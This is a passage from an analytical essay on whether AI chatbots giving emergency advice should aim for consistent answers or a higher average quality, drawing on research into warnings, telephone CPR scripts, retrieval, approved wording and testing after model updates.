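This kind of false reassurance is hard for a user to notice. None of the 57 falsely reassuring answers stated outright that there was no alert, so they contained no obvious false claim to check. The assistant had access to the current weather, and its description of a calm afternoon may have been accurate. A flood warning can arrive while the sky overhead is still clear, and looking out of the window would then seem to confirm the answer. Unless the assistant tells them, users also can't know whether it checked for alerts and found none or never checked.

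People who already know which details matter are best able to avoid a weak answer. They can mention that the inhaler has failed, say which country they are in, or look up the official warning themselves. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) points out that when chatbots treat language as a clue to country, the user has to spot any mismatch, and people who know little about local institutions are least able to do so. A tourist or recent immigrant may not know that the advice suits another country's health system.

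Tests may also overestimate how well chatbots serve people who struggle to explain themselves, because developers often use simulated patients who are cooperative and articulate. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations with a health chatbot and found that people differed widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion.

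In a disaster, even someone who writes clearly can get weaker advice if they have only an offline app, because it can't fetch new alerts.

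## Is consistency worth more than a higher average?

Consistency is worth more than a higher average when the typical answer is already good enough to act on and the bad answers do serious harm. When the typical answer is too weak to help, the average matters more, and making answers more even can leave more people without help. The argument for consistency as a target has five premises:

1. A person in danger acts on one answer and can't average several.
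2. Harm jumps when the quality of an answer falls below a floor.
3. A bad answer sounds as assured as a good one, so people can't tell which to ignore.
4. Conflicting advice delays protective action.
5. People with equal needs have an equal claim to good help.

All five are at least partly true, but they don't all support the same kind of consistency.

### Acting on one answer

Someone whose father has just stopped breathing will probably follow the first instructions on the screen.

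Research on public warnings suggests that people with more time behave differently. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) says that most people who receive a warning look for more information. Each time they find some, they decide again whether they understand the warning, believe it and think it applies to them. Researchers call this search "milling", and the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) discusses it as part of the delay between an alert and protective action. After a false missile alert in Hawaii, most residents who answered a survey said they had looked for more information instead of taking shelter immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*.

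People can also combine several sources sensibly. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn showed 349 students pairs of snow forecasts and asked how much snow they expected. When the forecasts differed, the students' estimates were on average only about a quarter of an inch from the midpoint. However, this works because forecasts are numbers, and a person who gets one answer advising them to stay and another advising them to leave has to choose between them.

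The premise is therefore strongest for emergencies that leave only seconds or minutes to act, such as choking. It is weaker for a threat such as a river that may flood tomorrow, because people have time to check a chatbot's advice.

### How harm rises as quality falls

Little direct evidence shows that harm jumps at a particular score, because researchers usually score the answers and don't follow what happens to people who act on them. Some faults clearly make advice useless all at once. A phone number with one wrong digit won't connect, and a route over a collapsed bridge won't get anyone out. Other faults only make advice less useful. CPR instructions that leave out how fast to push are worse than complete ones, but much better than nothing.

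Spread in scores can matter even if harm doesn't jump suddenly at a particular score. If every lost point did the same amount of harm, a 10 for one person and a 4 for another would do the same total harm as two 7s. But points lost near the bottom of the scale seem likely to do more harm for most first aid, which would make two 7s better. An answer that scores 10 may be a clearer explanation than one that scores 8, whereas an answer that scores 2 instead of 4 may include an instruction to give water to an unconscious person.

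For some tasks, though, only a nearly perfect answer is useful. If someone has to follow ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result, a 7 may help no more than a 4, in which case a 10 and a 4 would be better than two 7s.

The three invented assistants from earlier all average 7 out of 10. A always scores 7, B scores 10 in two emergencies, 7 in a third and 1 for drowning, and C scores 10 or 4 at random. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help, divided equally among the four emergencies, and an answer helps only if it reaches the floor. The number of people each assistant helps then depends heavily on where the floor is.

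| Assistant | People helped with a floor of 5 | People helped with a floor of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 750 | 500 |
| C | 500 | 500 |

With a floor of 5, replacing C with A would help another 500 people without raising the average. With a floor of 8, A would help no one, whereas C would help 500 people. When the average is below the floor, only an unusually good answer helps anyone, so variation in quality is an advantage.

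The same reasoning shows roughly how much the average would have to rise to match a given gain in consistency. If scores follow a bell curve, the share below the floor depends on how many standard deviations separate the floor from the average.

| Average | Floor | Below the floor, standard deviation of 2 | Below the floor, standard deviation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 16% | 2% |
| 5.5 | 5 | 40% | 31% |
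| 7 | 8 | 69% | 84% |

In the first row, halving the spread prevents as many failures as raising the average by two points, from 7 to 9. In the second, it prevents only as many as raising the average by half a point, and in the third, it increases failures. A developer with a mediocre assistant should therefore usually work on the average first, and one with a good assistant should look for the remaining bad answers. The percentages are only illustrative because real scores won't follow a bell curve exactly, especially if failures cluster in one emergency, as B's do.

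### Bad answers that sound assured

Spread would be much less harmful if people could recognise the bad answers. Suppose C attached a reliable warning to every answer that scored 4. Someone with a little time could keep asking until an answer came without a warning. They would need two attempts on average and always end up with a 10, which is better than anything A offers. If B flagged its bad answers too, people asking about drowning still wouldn't get a good one, but they would know to look elsewhere.

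Rabanser and colleagues count this ability as part of reliability, because well-judged confidence lets people decide whether to act on an answer, check it or leave the decision to someone else. Current evidence suggests chatbots often lack it. In the psychiatric study described earlier, the models' reported confidence was high in every emergency they missed.

People can't reliably test an assistant by asking it the same question twice. As described earlier, this doesn't expose B's weakness, and with C it often leaves people to choose between a good answer and a bad one. In a quarter of cases, both of C's answers are bad, and their agreement is misleading.

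The need for consistency therefore depends partly on how well an assistant recognises its own mistakes. If its warnings about possible mistakes became reliable, a developer could accept more variation in its advice for people who have time to ask again, but even a reliable warning would delay someone giving CPR.

### Conflicting advice

Guides to crisis communication commonly tell officials to "speak with one voice". *Speak with One Voice* (Sandman, 2006) quotes a handbook from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that says inconsistent messages "will quickly torpedo credibility of experts". Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, helped write the handbook but couldn't persuade its editors to drop the passage. *Speaking with One Voice* (Clarke, Chess and colleagues, 2006) notes that nobody had examined this advice conceptually or tested it.

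Later experiments give it limited support. In November 2017, four Swiss weather services issued different rain warnings for the area around Lake Lugano. One forecast up to 70 mm in 24 hours and another more than 100 mm, but only 50 mm fell. An online experiment in *To act or not to act* (Weyrich, 2020) used warnings based on this event. Participants imagined they were about to hold their birthday barbecue by the lake. Each saw two rain warnings, then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they would cancel the party and that they would look for more information. The table gives the average ratings for the 1,195 people in the analysis.

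| Pair of warnings | Cancel the party | Look for more information |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Different design, same forecast | 3.70 | 3.46 |
| Same design, different forecast | 3.78 | 3.39 |
| Different design and forecast | 3.56 | 3.63 |

People who saw the least consistent warnings were less inclined to cancel and more inclined to keep searching, but the differences were small. A different forecast alone, the condition closest to two chatbots giving conflicting advice, had no statistically significant effect on either answer. The second warning was also milder whenever the forecasts differed, which could have made people less worried whether or not they noticed a conflict.

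Another weakness is that the setting was imagined. In the same thesis, warnings that described the likely effects of bad weather made people more willing to protect themselves in a hypothetical scenario, but Weyrich found no effect when a weather app sent such warnings before real windstorms.

People sometimes search for more information because a message is incomplete, even when no other message contradicts it. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, found that longer warnings made people less inclined to search for and confirm information. A chatbot might therefore reduce delay by giving a complete answer, although someone with a pan on fire still needs a short one.

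Conflicting information can lead people to act or to hold back. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave. Mileti and Peek report that 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. By contrast, Su and colleagues cite a survey finding that inconsistent evacuation orders before Hurricane Katrina contributed to some African American residents' reluctance to leave.

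In their own experiment, disagreement between forecasts made people more cautious. The students advised schools whether to close, based on two forecasts. They lost 2 points if they advised closing, and 6 if they advised staying open and at least six inches of snow fell. They advised closing 63% of the time when the forecasts disagreed and 57% when the forecasts agreed. This caution was sensible because heavy snow fell in half of the main trials, so closing lost fewer points on average.

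The students also rated their trust in one of the forecasters from 1 to 6. Before they knew how much snow had fallen, they gave 3.11 if the two forecasts agreed and 2.95 if they disagreed. Once they knew the outcome, accuracy mattered far more, and they gave 3.51 if the forecast was accurate and 2.40 if it was inaccurate. Su and colleagues conclude that forecasters should put accuracy before consistency. The experiment used small rewards and couldn't reproduce the fear of a real emergency, but it suggests that making a chatbot repeat a wrong answer would be a poor way to earn trust.

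Trust affects what people do. *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards*, a systematic review, reports that people who distrust official warnings have weaker intentions to protect themselves. *Measuring the Burden of Infodemics*, a summary of a World Health Organization conference, lists conflicting guidance and late information among the things that can erode trust.

Sandman argues that people can handle different opinions about what officials should do, but have trouble with conflicting claims about what officials have decided. Unexplained differences can also make people angry. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, health authorities in Florida and Washington took nasal swabs from hundreds of people who might have been exposed. New Jersey took fewer because swabs can show where anthrax has spread but can't reliably show whether a person is infected. Officials there didn't explain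 this, and many postal workers thought the state was denying them a test.

By this reasoning, a chatbot does damage if it tells one resident that an evacuation order is in force and tells a neighbour that it isn't. Giving them different advice may be fine if each answer explains why. Preparing people for changes may also help. *Brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* reports that a short warning beforehand could offset the harm from changing guidance.

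This research also applies only to people who notice a conflict. Song and colleagues argue that inconsistent replies leave people unsure what to believe, but someone who sees only one reply can't compare it with another. The problem arises when relatives compare the replies they received, when someone asks twice, or when a chatbot's advice contradicts a warning siren.

Answers of similar quality can also contradict each other. Two answers to a flood question could both deserve an 8 even if one recommends moving to the upper floor and the other recommends leaving now. The research on warnings therefore supports agreement on facts, official orders and the main protective action more than it supports low spread in quality.

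### Equal need and equal claims

Song and colleagues also base their case on fairness. They cite research showing that bias in how authorities and charities respond to people in crisis has given some people worse access to aid and led to distrust. If two people face the same danger, it is hard to justify giving one of them worse help because of the language they speak. Yet in the headache test described earlier, when no location was given, the model told 30% of English-speaking patients and no Hindi-speaking ones to go to the emergency room.

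The argument that a company doesn't owe every user the same service may be fair for some paid features, but it is much weaker for a city's emergency assistant, which exists to serve all residents. Some emergencies are also harder to advise on than others, and a weak answer about a rare poison isn't necessarily unfair if nobody knows how to give a better one. The complaint about uneven advice is strongest when a developer could have fixed the weakness and chose to work on something else.

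C is fairer than B in that it gives everyone the same chance of a good answer, whatever their emergency, while B gives people at a drowning no chance. But C fails twice as many people when the floor is 5, and an equal chance of getting dangerous advice isn't much of a benefit, so fairness can't be the only test. The premise supports equally good help for people with equal needs, provided that the help is good enough to use.

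### Measuring average harm instead

A critic could accept everything above about dangerous answers and still see no need for a separate consistency target. On this view, researchers are averaging the wrong thing and should instead average estimates of the harm each answer is likely to cause.

Suppose answers scoring 7 or 10 never lead to a preventable death, answers scoring 4 do in 2% of cases, and answers scoring 1 do in 20% (the numbers are invented). If the four emergencies are equally common, the average risk is zero with A, 5% with B and 1% with C. These averages already account for the spread in scores, because the bad answers add far more harm than the good ones remove.

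Average harm can also reflect how often each emergency occurs, unlike a simple consistency score such as the spread of the four scenario averages. If only one question in 100 were about drowning, B's average risk would fall to 0.2%, and B would be safer overall than C.

I think this objection is a sound one against treating low spread as a goal in itself. If researchers knew the harm from every answer, they could minimise it directly, and consistency would be valuable only for preventing harm. But they rarely know this, and until they do, the measures of the worst answers described earlier are a practical substitute, because they focus on the answers likely to do the most harm.

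Measuring average harm also doesn't solve the fairness problem. When drownings are rare, B's average looks excellent, but each person who asks about one still faces a 20% risk. A developer who looked only at the average would have little reason to fix this. Reporting the worst scenario separately would make that risk visible, and this is the version of the consistency target that the objection doesn't refute.

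### Making good answers worse

A developer could make B perfectly consistent by lowering all its scores to 1, which would help nobody. Philosophers call this "levelling down" and use it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake, since it takes benefits from some people and gives nothing to others.

An agency with good intentions could make its advice equal by making it worse. Suppose a city's assistant gives good answers in English and weak ones in Hindi. Switching off the English version would make the service equal, but Hindi speakers would be no safer. Replacing every answer with "Call emergency services" would have a similar effect. That advice is reasonable for someone who can reach an ambulance quickly, but a parent whose baby is choking also needs to know what to do in the meantime.

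A consistency score can also fall when a model's advice improves. Suppose a developer raises A's scores for asthma attacks, floods and house fires from 7 to 10, but can't raise its score for drowning above 7. The average rises from 7 to 9.25 and nobody gets a worse answer, yet the spread score used earlier falls from 1 to about 0.87.

The usual reply is to give priority to people who would get the worst answers, instead of trying to close the gap between them and everyone else. This rules out levelling down, because making the good answers worse doesn't improve the bad ones. It also allows the improvement to A.

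However, the worst answers can't have absolute priority. If they did, a developer would have to raise the score for one rare emergency from 1 to 2 before raising the scores for several common ones from 4 to 10. With a floor of 5, the first change would still leave the answer below the floor, while the others would help many people. A workable target would give extra weight to improving the worst answers, especially when that would make them safe to use, and would never count making a good answer worse as progress.

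### Compared with no help

Judging an answer bad also requires considering what the person would have done without it. Bittle (2026), in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*, quotes Amber Silver, who studies disaster communication at the University at Albany. Silver says that people caught in extreme weather urgently need facts but have almost no way to get reliable data about their situation. An assistant that gives uneven advice may be much better for them than no assistant.

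Suppose people on their own would do about as well as people following an answer that scored 3. C would then help everyone who used it, including those who got a 4. B would help in three emergencies but make people at a drowning worse off, because its advice there scores only 1. Withdrawing C because its scores vary would therefore hurt all its users. B would need only its drowning advice replaced.

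The comparison changes if a better source is available. Suppose someone could quickly reach an emergency dispatcher whose advice would score 8. A, which always scores 7, would be one point worse in every emergency, while C would be two points better in half of them and four points worse in the rest. An assistant can also do harm by seeming good enough that people don't look further. For example, someone who reads that no dangerous weather is coming may never check the official warnings.

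Being better than no help is too low a standard for an assistant when people can easily get other advice. A more useful minimum is the best help the person could realistically get in time. This minimum would be lower on a remote mountain than in a city. An assistant that fell below it should send people to the better source first.

This version of the target requires that people who rely on an assistant don't end up worse off than they would have been without it. The assistant doesn't have to be equally good at everything before anyone may use it.

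### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

Consistency can also make errors more dangerous by making them happen together. Suppose 10,000 people in a flooded city ask the same assistant what to do, and each has a 1% chance of getting a dangerous answer. If the errors are independent, about 100 people will get a dangerous answer, and almost always between 70 and 130. If everyone gets the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a dangerous one and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is 100 in both cases, but rescuers who can reach 100 people may be unable to reach 10,000.

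Shared errors also make it harder for people to check advice by comparing answers. If three relatives ask separately and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two get a dangerous answer is about 3 in 10,000. If they all get the same answer, the chance is 1 in 100, and the agreement may make them more confident. In the snow experiment, students trusted a wrong forecast a little less if the other forecaster had agreed with it (2.31) than if the other had disagreed (2.49). Disagreement seems to have prepared them for a possible mistake.

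Using an assistant from a different company may not solve this. In the radiology study by Wind and colleagues, 33 of 34 models chose a dangerous option on the same question.

One advantage of shared errors is that officials can correct them with a single announcement and a developer can fix them with a single update. Random errors are harder to find. But during a fast-moving fire, a correction would help only if somebody noticed the error within minutes.

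Advice that is right for each person can even be wrong for the group. Suppose 1,000 cars have to leave a town with two safe roads, each of which can carry 500 cars an hour. The northern road is slightly faster when it is empty, so an assistant recommends it to everyone. All the cars then take two hours to get onto the road, instead of the one hour it would take if half went south. The assistant's answers would be perfectly consistent, and anyone who scored them one at a time might give them all full marks.

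Although the roads in this example are invented, congestion is a real danger in wildfires. Traffic jams delay evacuees, increase their risk and get in the way of emergency crews, according to an article by a hazards researcher on PreventionWeb. PreventionWeb's *When are wildfire evacuations most dangerous* reports that 35 of the 173 people who died in Australia's Black Saturday fires of 2009 were evacuating at the time. It also reports that seeing other vehicles on the evacuation routes had the strongest influence on when people left. A chatbot that told thousands of people to leave at once could therefore also affect neighbours who had never asked it anything.

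Mileti and Peek warn that evacuees from safe areas can overload the roads and endanger those closest to the hazard. They recommend that warnings also tell people in safe areas that they are not in danger, and explain why. If an assistant advised everyone to evacuate "just in case", the advice would seem cautious to each person who received it, but the resulting traffic could trap the people closest to the hazard.

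The objection rules out identical instructions for everyone, but not equally good ones. Two neighbourhoods can get different routes that are equally clear, current and safe. To plan these routes, an assistant would need to know what local officials have decided and how full the roads are, because choosing routes at random could send people towards the fire. It should also explain why the routes differ, such as to keep the southern road clear for the hospital, so that neighbours who compare answers don't conclude that one must be wrong.

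## Ways to make emergency advice more consistent

Emergency call centres needed to give consistent advice long before chatbots existed. Many give call-takers a script of questions and instructions so that the help callers receive doesn't depend on who answers. One example is telephone CPR, in which a call-taker coaches the caller through CPR until an ambulance arrives.

### Telephone CPR

The American Heart Association's *Public Safety Answering Point Recommendations* set out the steps for American call-takers:

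1. Verify the address.
2. Send an ambulance as soon as it is clear that the call is about a medical emergency.
3. Ask whether the patient is conscious.
4. If not, ask whether the patient is breathing normally.
5. If not, start CPR instructions without delay.

Two medical questions are enough because the call-taker doesn't need to know why the patient collapsed. Call-takers can reword the questions, for example by asking "Is the patient awake?" if a caller doesn't understand "conscious".

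For *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, Perera, Birnie and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten call-takers in Western Australia, where the job requires no clinical background. One said the script gives "a level playing field to everyone who calls up", so callers don't have to be lucky enough to reach someone with medical knowledge.

Small differences in wording may matter. In *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2025), Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of real calls. In one study, 97% of callers agreed to do CPR when the call-taker told them they were "going to" do it, but 43% agreed when asked whether they "wanted to". Some call-takers may have used the softer wording because the caller already sounded reluctant, so the wording might not explain the whole gap.

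Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, analysed 200 Scottish calls in which call-takers gave CPR instructions. Someone started CPR in 94% of them, a higher rate than in many other studies, partly because the researchers excluded callers who weren't with the patient. In the studies that Imbriaco and colleagues reviewed, between 23.5% and 50.3% of callers refused to do CPR.

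The median time from recognising the cardiac arrest to the first compression was 151 seconds. The American Heart Association (AHA)'s *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* set a goal of under 150 seconds from the start of the call, and another AHA page gives 120 seconds. Much of the delay came after the call-taker gave an instruction. The table shows the median time callers took to get the patient flat on the floor.

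| Problem | With the problem | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller thinks the patient is too heavy | 136 s | 33 s |
| Caller doubts their own physical ability | 101 s | 26 s |
| Caller is afraid of doing harm | 92 s | 36 s |
| Caller is upset | 65 s | 34 s |

A call-taker can respond to each of these problems as it comes up, but a chatbot that sends all the CPR instructions in one message can do so only if the person stops to type a reply.

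The evidence on survival is mixed. Imbriaco and colleagues cite a study in which survival rose by 8% after a region sent its cardiac arrest calls to a specialised centre, but the change also gave the call-takers more practice. *Evaluation of telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation recommendations for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* examined 2,574 cardiac arrests and found little or no link between meeting performance targets for telephone CPR and survival. The evidence that coaching gets more people to start CPR is stronger than the evidence that meeting a particular time target saves lives.

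### Where scripts fail

Scripts make advice consistent only if call-takers follow them. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a systematic review, lists poor adherence to scripts among the main reasons call-takers miss cardiac arrests. Call-takers also recognised arrests more slowly when they asked about the caller's main complaint before checking consciousness and breathing. In *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment*, six Spanish dispatchers took between 50 seconds and almost four minutes to recognise a simulated arrest, and only half stressed how deep chest compressions should be.

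Callers can also misunderstand a question that the call-taker reads correctly. Someone in cardiac arrest may gasp or make snoring sounds, which callers often report as breathing. The Australian script has an extra check in which the caller says "now" each time the patient breathes in. One call-taker told Perera and colleagues that callers constantly misunderstand this check, and suggested first telling them to watch the chest or stomach rise and fall.

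A caller's conclusion can be wrong. Imbriaco and colleagues found that in about 20% of cardiac arrest calls, the caller said the patient was already dead. These callers refused CPR more often than others (38% against 10%), yet 15% of these patients regained a heartbeat. A chatbot that accepted "he's dead" as fact might offer condolences when it should explain CPR.

The telephone script is designed to accept the risk of giving CPR to people who don't need it. A Singapore study in the same review reported a false-positive rate of 40%. Callers received CPR instructions in about half of those cases, with no reported complications. The American Heart Association puts the risk of injury from mistaken compressions at 1 in 50, with no internal injuries in the research it cites. That risk is small compared with the risk of leaving a cardiac arrest untreated.

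But this caution has limits. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of English call handlers, concluded that following the existing script more strictly might help, but that adding more warning terms would cause more false alarms and harm the ambulance service as a whole.

### Official guidance and example answers

Retrieval lets a chatbot base its answers on official guidance without the developer writing a script for every emergency. *SafeMate* (Jiao, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that searches documents from FEMA, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other sources, writes an answer, then checks it against the documents. A judge model scored the assistant's answers to 100 questions about emergency preparedness. They averaged 4.12 out of 5 for being grounded in evidence, compared with 2.80 for GPT-4o without retrieval,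 but the two systems scored almost the same for correctness (4.74 and 4.73).

Retrieval made the answers easier to trace to a source, but no more correct on average. GPT-4o had little room to improve on these questions, and a test of recent or local information might have shown a larger benefit. The paper reports only averages, so it doesn't show whether retrieval made the answers more consistent.

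Retrieval can make the quality of advice less consistent if the source itself varies in quality. In the first-aid test by Salvi and colleagues, adding a similar question and answer to the prompt improved four of the model's answers by 1.25 to 1.75 points out of 5 and made four others worse by 0.75 to 1 point. The effect depended on whether the example followed the guidelines. The researchers had already turned retrieval off for seven topics with missing or potentially misleading examples, including drowning and infant choking.

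*DAISY* (He, Pelaia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot with retrieval beat one without it on six of seven kinds of disaster, losing only on hurricanes. But the two chatbots used different models and the scoring favoured longer answers, so the result is weak evidence for retrieval.

Developers can also write the example answers themselves. In the hurricane study by Song and colleagues, this worked nearly as well as fusion and needed only one answer from the model. Developers would have to write a good example for each emergency and keep it current, because an outdated example of infant CPR could lead the model to repeat the same mistake to every parent who asked.

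### Expert-approved wording

Even when a language model has the right document, it can leave out details when rephrasing the text. For this reason, Cook, Peters and colleagues (2024) decided not to let a language model write directly to patients in Brisa, the British asthma chatbot they were developing. *A text-based conversational agent for asthma support* reports that they tried ChatGPT on questions Brisa couldn't yet answer, and that its replies were natural and useful but sometimes incomplete. The researchers point out that experts have carefully refined the standard advice for an asthma attack, and that a paraphrase could cause harm by dropping a caveat about certain medications.

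Brisa handles a typed question as follows:

1. Software compares the question with a database of questions and answers that medical professionals have approved.
2. If it finds a match, it sends the approved answer unchanged.
3. If it finds none, it directs the person to a reputable website and an asthma helpline.
4. GPT-3.5 drafts an answer that the person doesn't see. A specialist can later correct it and add it to the database.

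Every question that matches the same entry gets the same words. The main risk is a wrong match. If software confused a drowning with an ordinary collapse, for example, the person would get approved instructions for the wrong emergency. In the trial, only 12 people used the question feature, and they asked 24 questions, which is too few to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

Users also found Brisa limited. In the exit surveys, 80% trusted its accuracy, but only 46% found its responses personal. In the final round, 27% said they would recommend it to a friend with asthma. The researchers think ChatGPT's growing popularity during the 2023 trial raised people's expectations. A robotic tone matters little during an asthma attack, but people who dislike an assistant may not open it when they need it.

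Models have improved a lot since then, so they may leave out important steps less often, but they still write a new answer each time. As a compromise, Cook and colleagues suggest using approved text for high-risk topics, such as asthma attacks, and generated answers with safeguards for the rest. For emergency advice, the approved text could cover the first instructions, and the model could then answer follow-up questions such as "what if she's too heavy to move?"

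### Live alerts

Approved text can't include a warning issued ten minutes ago, but developers can connect an assistant to official alerts. As described earlier, the weather assistant tested by Fadurudeen stopped giving false reassurance once it had access to official alerts. How developers connect the alerts also matters. This assistant received each alert's headline, severity, urgency and area, but not the full description or the official instructions. It could therefore receive a flood warning and still give different advice from the officials who issued it.

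Fadurudeen thinks the three requests that failed in that test hit a 500-token limit, because successful repeats used nearly all of it. If so, people in the most complicated situations would be most likely to get no answer. Raising the limit would be a simple fix. Fadurudeen also recommends that assistants distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked", since only the first gives information about the danger.

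### Checking a draft before sending it

A developer can also list the steps that an answer about each emergency must include and the instructions it must never give. Software then compares each draft with the list. If a step is missing, the model can try again or the software can send approved text instead.

Salvi and colleagues tested a simpler check. Their small model reviewed its own answers for eight kinds of dangerous advice, such as removing a tourniquet. If it judged an answer unsafe, the app replaced it with a general message to keep the person still, watch their breathing, and give them no food, drink or medication. The average score hardly changed (2.32 with the check and 2.34 without), and at least one judge still found a dangerous instruction in 9 of the 41 answers. A model that doesn't know the right treatment is unlikely to notice when an answer leaves it out. The general message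 also didn't help someone who needed to stop severe bleeding.

Stronger models did much better when they had a correct answer for comparison. The test included 45 control answers, six of which contained a planted dangerous instruction. All four judge models caught all six and scored every control answer within the expected range. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, but the result suggests that a checker should be a more capable model with a specific answer key.

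Checking delays the answer because the software needs the whole draft before it can show the person any of it. On the test phone, the first words appeared after about 7 seconds and the full answer after 15, so waiting for the full answer would more than double the delay, even before the check began. A better design for urgent questions might show an approved first step immediately and check the rest while the person acts on it.

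### Passing urgent cases to a person

Sending urgent cases to a person works only if someone answers quickly. In one study reviewed by Imbriaco and colleagues, transferring cardiac arrest calls to a physician delayed the first compression by a median of 231.5 seconds, or almost four minutes. Training every call-taker to give CPR instructions could make the transfer unnecessary.

A chatbot should give the first instruction before or during a handover, as in the telephone script, where the caller learns what to do while the ambulance is on its way. The service that takes over also needs enough staff. Brisa's developers added a link to a live asthma nurse, but the nurse was available only during opening hours, and attacks can happen at any time.

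### When the network is down

An offline assistant can't transfer users to a person, so its advice has to be good enough by itself. Salvi and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on 4,441 first-aid questions and answers. This raised its average score from 1.26 to 2.34 out of 5 and cut the share of scores of 0 or 1 from 64.6% to 25.0%. The best version averaged 2.51 overall but 2.16 on life-threatening questions, and no judge considered any of its answers complete. The researchers conclude that it isn't ready for emergency use.

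Many of the failures were predictable. When direct pressure had failed to stop bleeding after ten minutes, the trained model recommended pressing for another 10 to 20 minutes and never mentioned a tourniquet. Only five of its training answers mentioned tourniquets, and none of its training answers recommended starting with five rescue breaths for a drowning, as the Australian and New Zealand guidelines do. Seven questions scored low in every version of the system, so asking them again wouldn't have helped.

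Existing apps, such as the one from the American Red Cross, already store first-aid instructions on the phone. The researchers chose a language model because it can answer questions in the user's own words and handle situations that an app doesn't cover. Developers could instead use a small model only to find the right stored page. The model might still return the wrong page, but it couldn't invent a wrong treatment.

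### Always telling people to call for help

The simplest way to make advice uniform is to tell everyone to call emergency services, or to refuse to say anything else. Telling people to call is often right, and Salvi and colleagues say that contacting emergency services should always come first when they are nearby. But this advice alone leaves the person with nothing to do until help arrives.

The advice is weakest where help is far away. In rural Western Australia, ambulances can take so long that call-takers have to keep callers motivated to continue CPR. After an earthquake, the phone network may not work. Refusing to advise is even worse, because the person may get neither instructions nor a reason to call. Imbriaco and colleagues report that survival from cardiac arrest falls by 7% to 10% for each minute without CPR.

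Sending everyone to emergency services would also make it harder for others to get through. One call-taker told Perera and colleagues about watching emergency calls queue for as long as five minutes, then learning that one was a cardiac arrest. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If it wrongly told even one in 1,000 of them to call an ambulance, and they all did, that would be 300,000 extra calls a week around the world. For comparison, the Scottish Ambulance Service receives about 700,000 emergency calls a year.

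Too many false alarms might also make people ignore later warnings, but the evidence is mixed. Fadurudeen cites two American studies of tornado warnings. Trainor and colleagues found that a county's false-alarm rate predicted how people responded to warnings, but did not predict how many false alarms they thought there had been. Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and concluded that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated. Neither study was about chatbots, which people can stop using more easily than they can avoid a siren.

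How readily an assistant should recommend emergency action depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Unneeded chest compressions rarely cause serious harm, but an unneeded evacuation can block a road that other people need. A good answer about a collapse would tell the person to call an ambulance on speakerphone and start CPR while they wait, and one about a sore throat would explain which changes should prompt a call.

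### After a model update

Call centres also offer a model for monitoring. The American Heart Association recommends reviewing every call in which someone attempted resuscitation and reporting trends each month. Centres should also check ambulance records, because a call-taker who missed a cardiac arrest wouldn't have recorded one. In a study cited by Imbriaco and colleagues, recognition of cardiac arrests rose by 7% after a centre shared its results with staff.

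The association sets two goals for recognising cardiac arrests: 75% of all confirmed cases, and 95% of those that the call-taker could have recognised. Using both makes it harder for a centre to improve its figures by excluding difficult calls. A chatbot company could similarly report its results both for all emergency questions and for only those that contained enough information.

Chatbot companies usually can't see what happened to the person, so they also need a fixed set of test cases. For weather emergencies, building one requires recording alerts while they are active. Fadurudeen saved 117 cases that anyone can replay through a new model, and the 585 model calls in the main study cost $4.73. Most of the effort went into reading and labelling 342 answers by hand, which was necessary because the automatic measure missed most of the false reassurance.

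A company could use such a set whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the documents:

1. Run the old and new versions several times on the same cases, including varied examples of each emergency, different wordings and cases where no alarm is needed.
2. Mix in answers of known quality to check that the judge model still scores them correctly.
3. Compare the versions case by case, and have an expert read every answer that became much worse or fell below the quality floor.
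4. If one emergency has become weaker, keep the old version or use approved text for it until the problem is fixed.

Comparing individual cases can reveal losses that an average hides. When Salvi and colleagues added retrieval to their first-aid model, the average score rose slightly, but only 19 of the 41 answers improved, while 13 got worse and 9 stayed the same. A company that looked only at the average would have released the change without knowing for which emergencies its advice had become worse.

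The test set also needs new cases, especially from real conversations that went wrong. Otherwise developers may gradually fit the assistant to the old questions.
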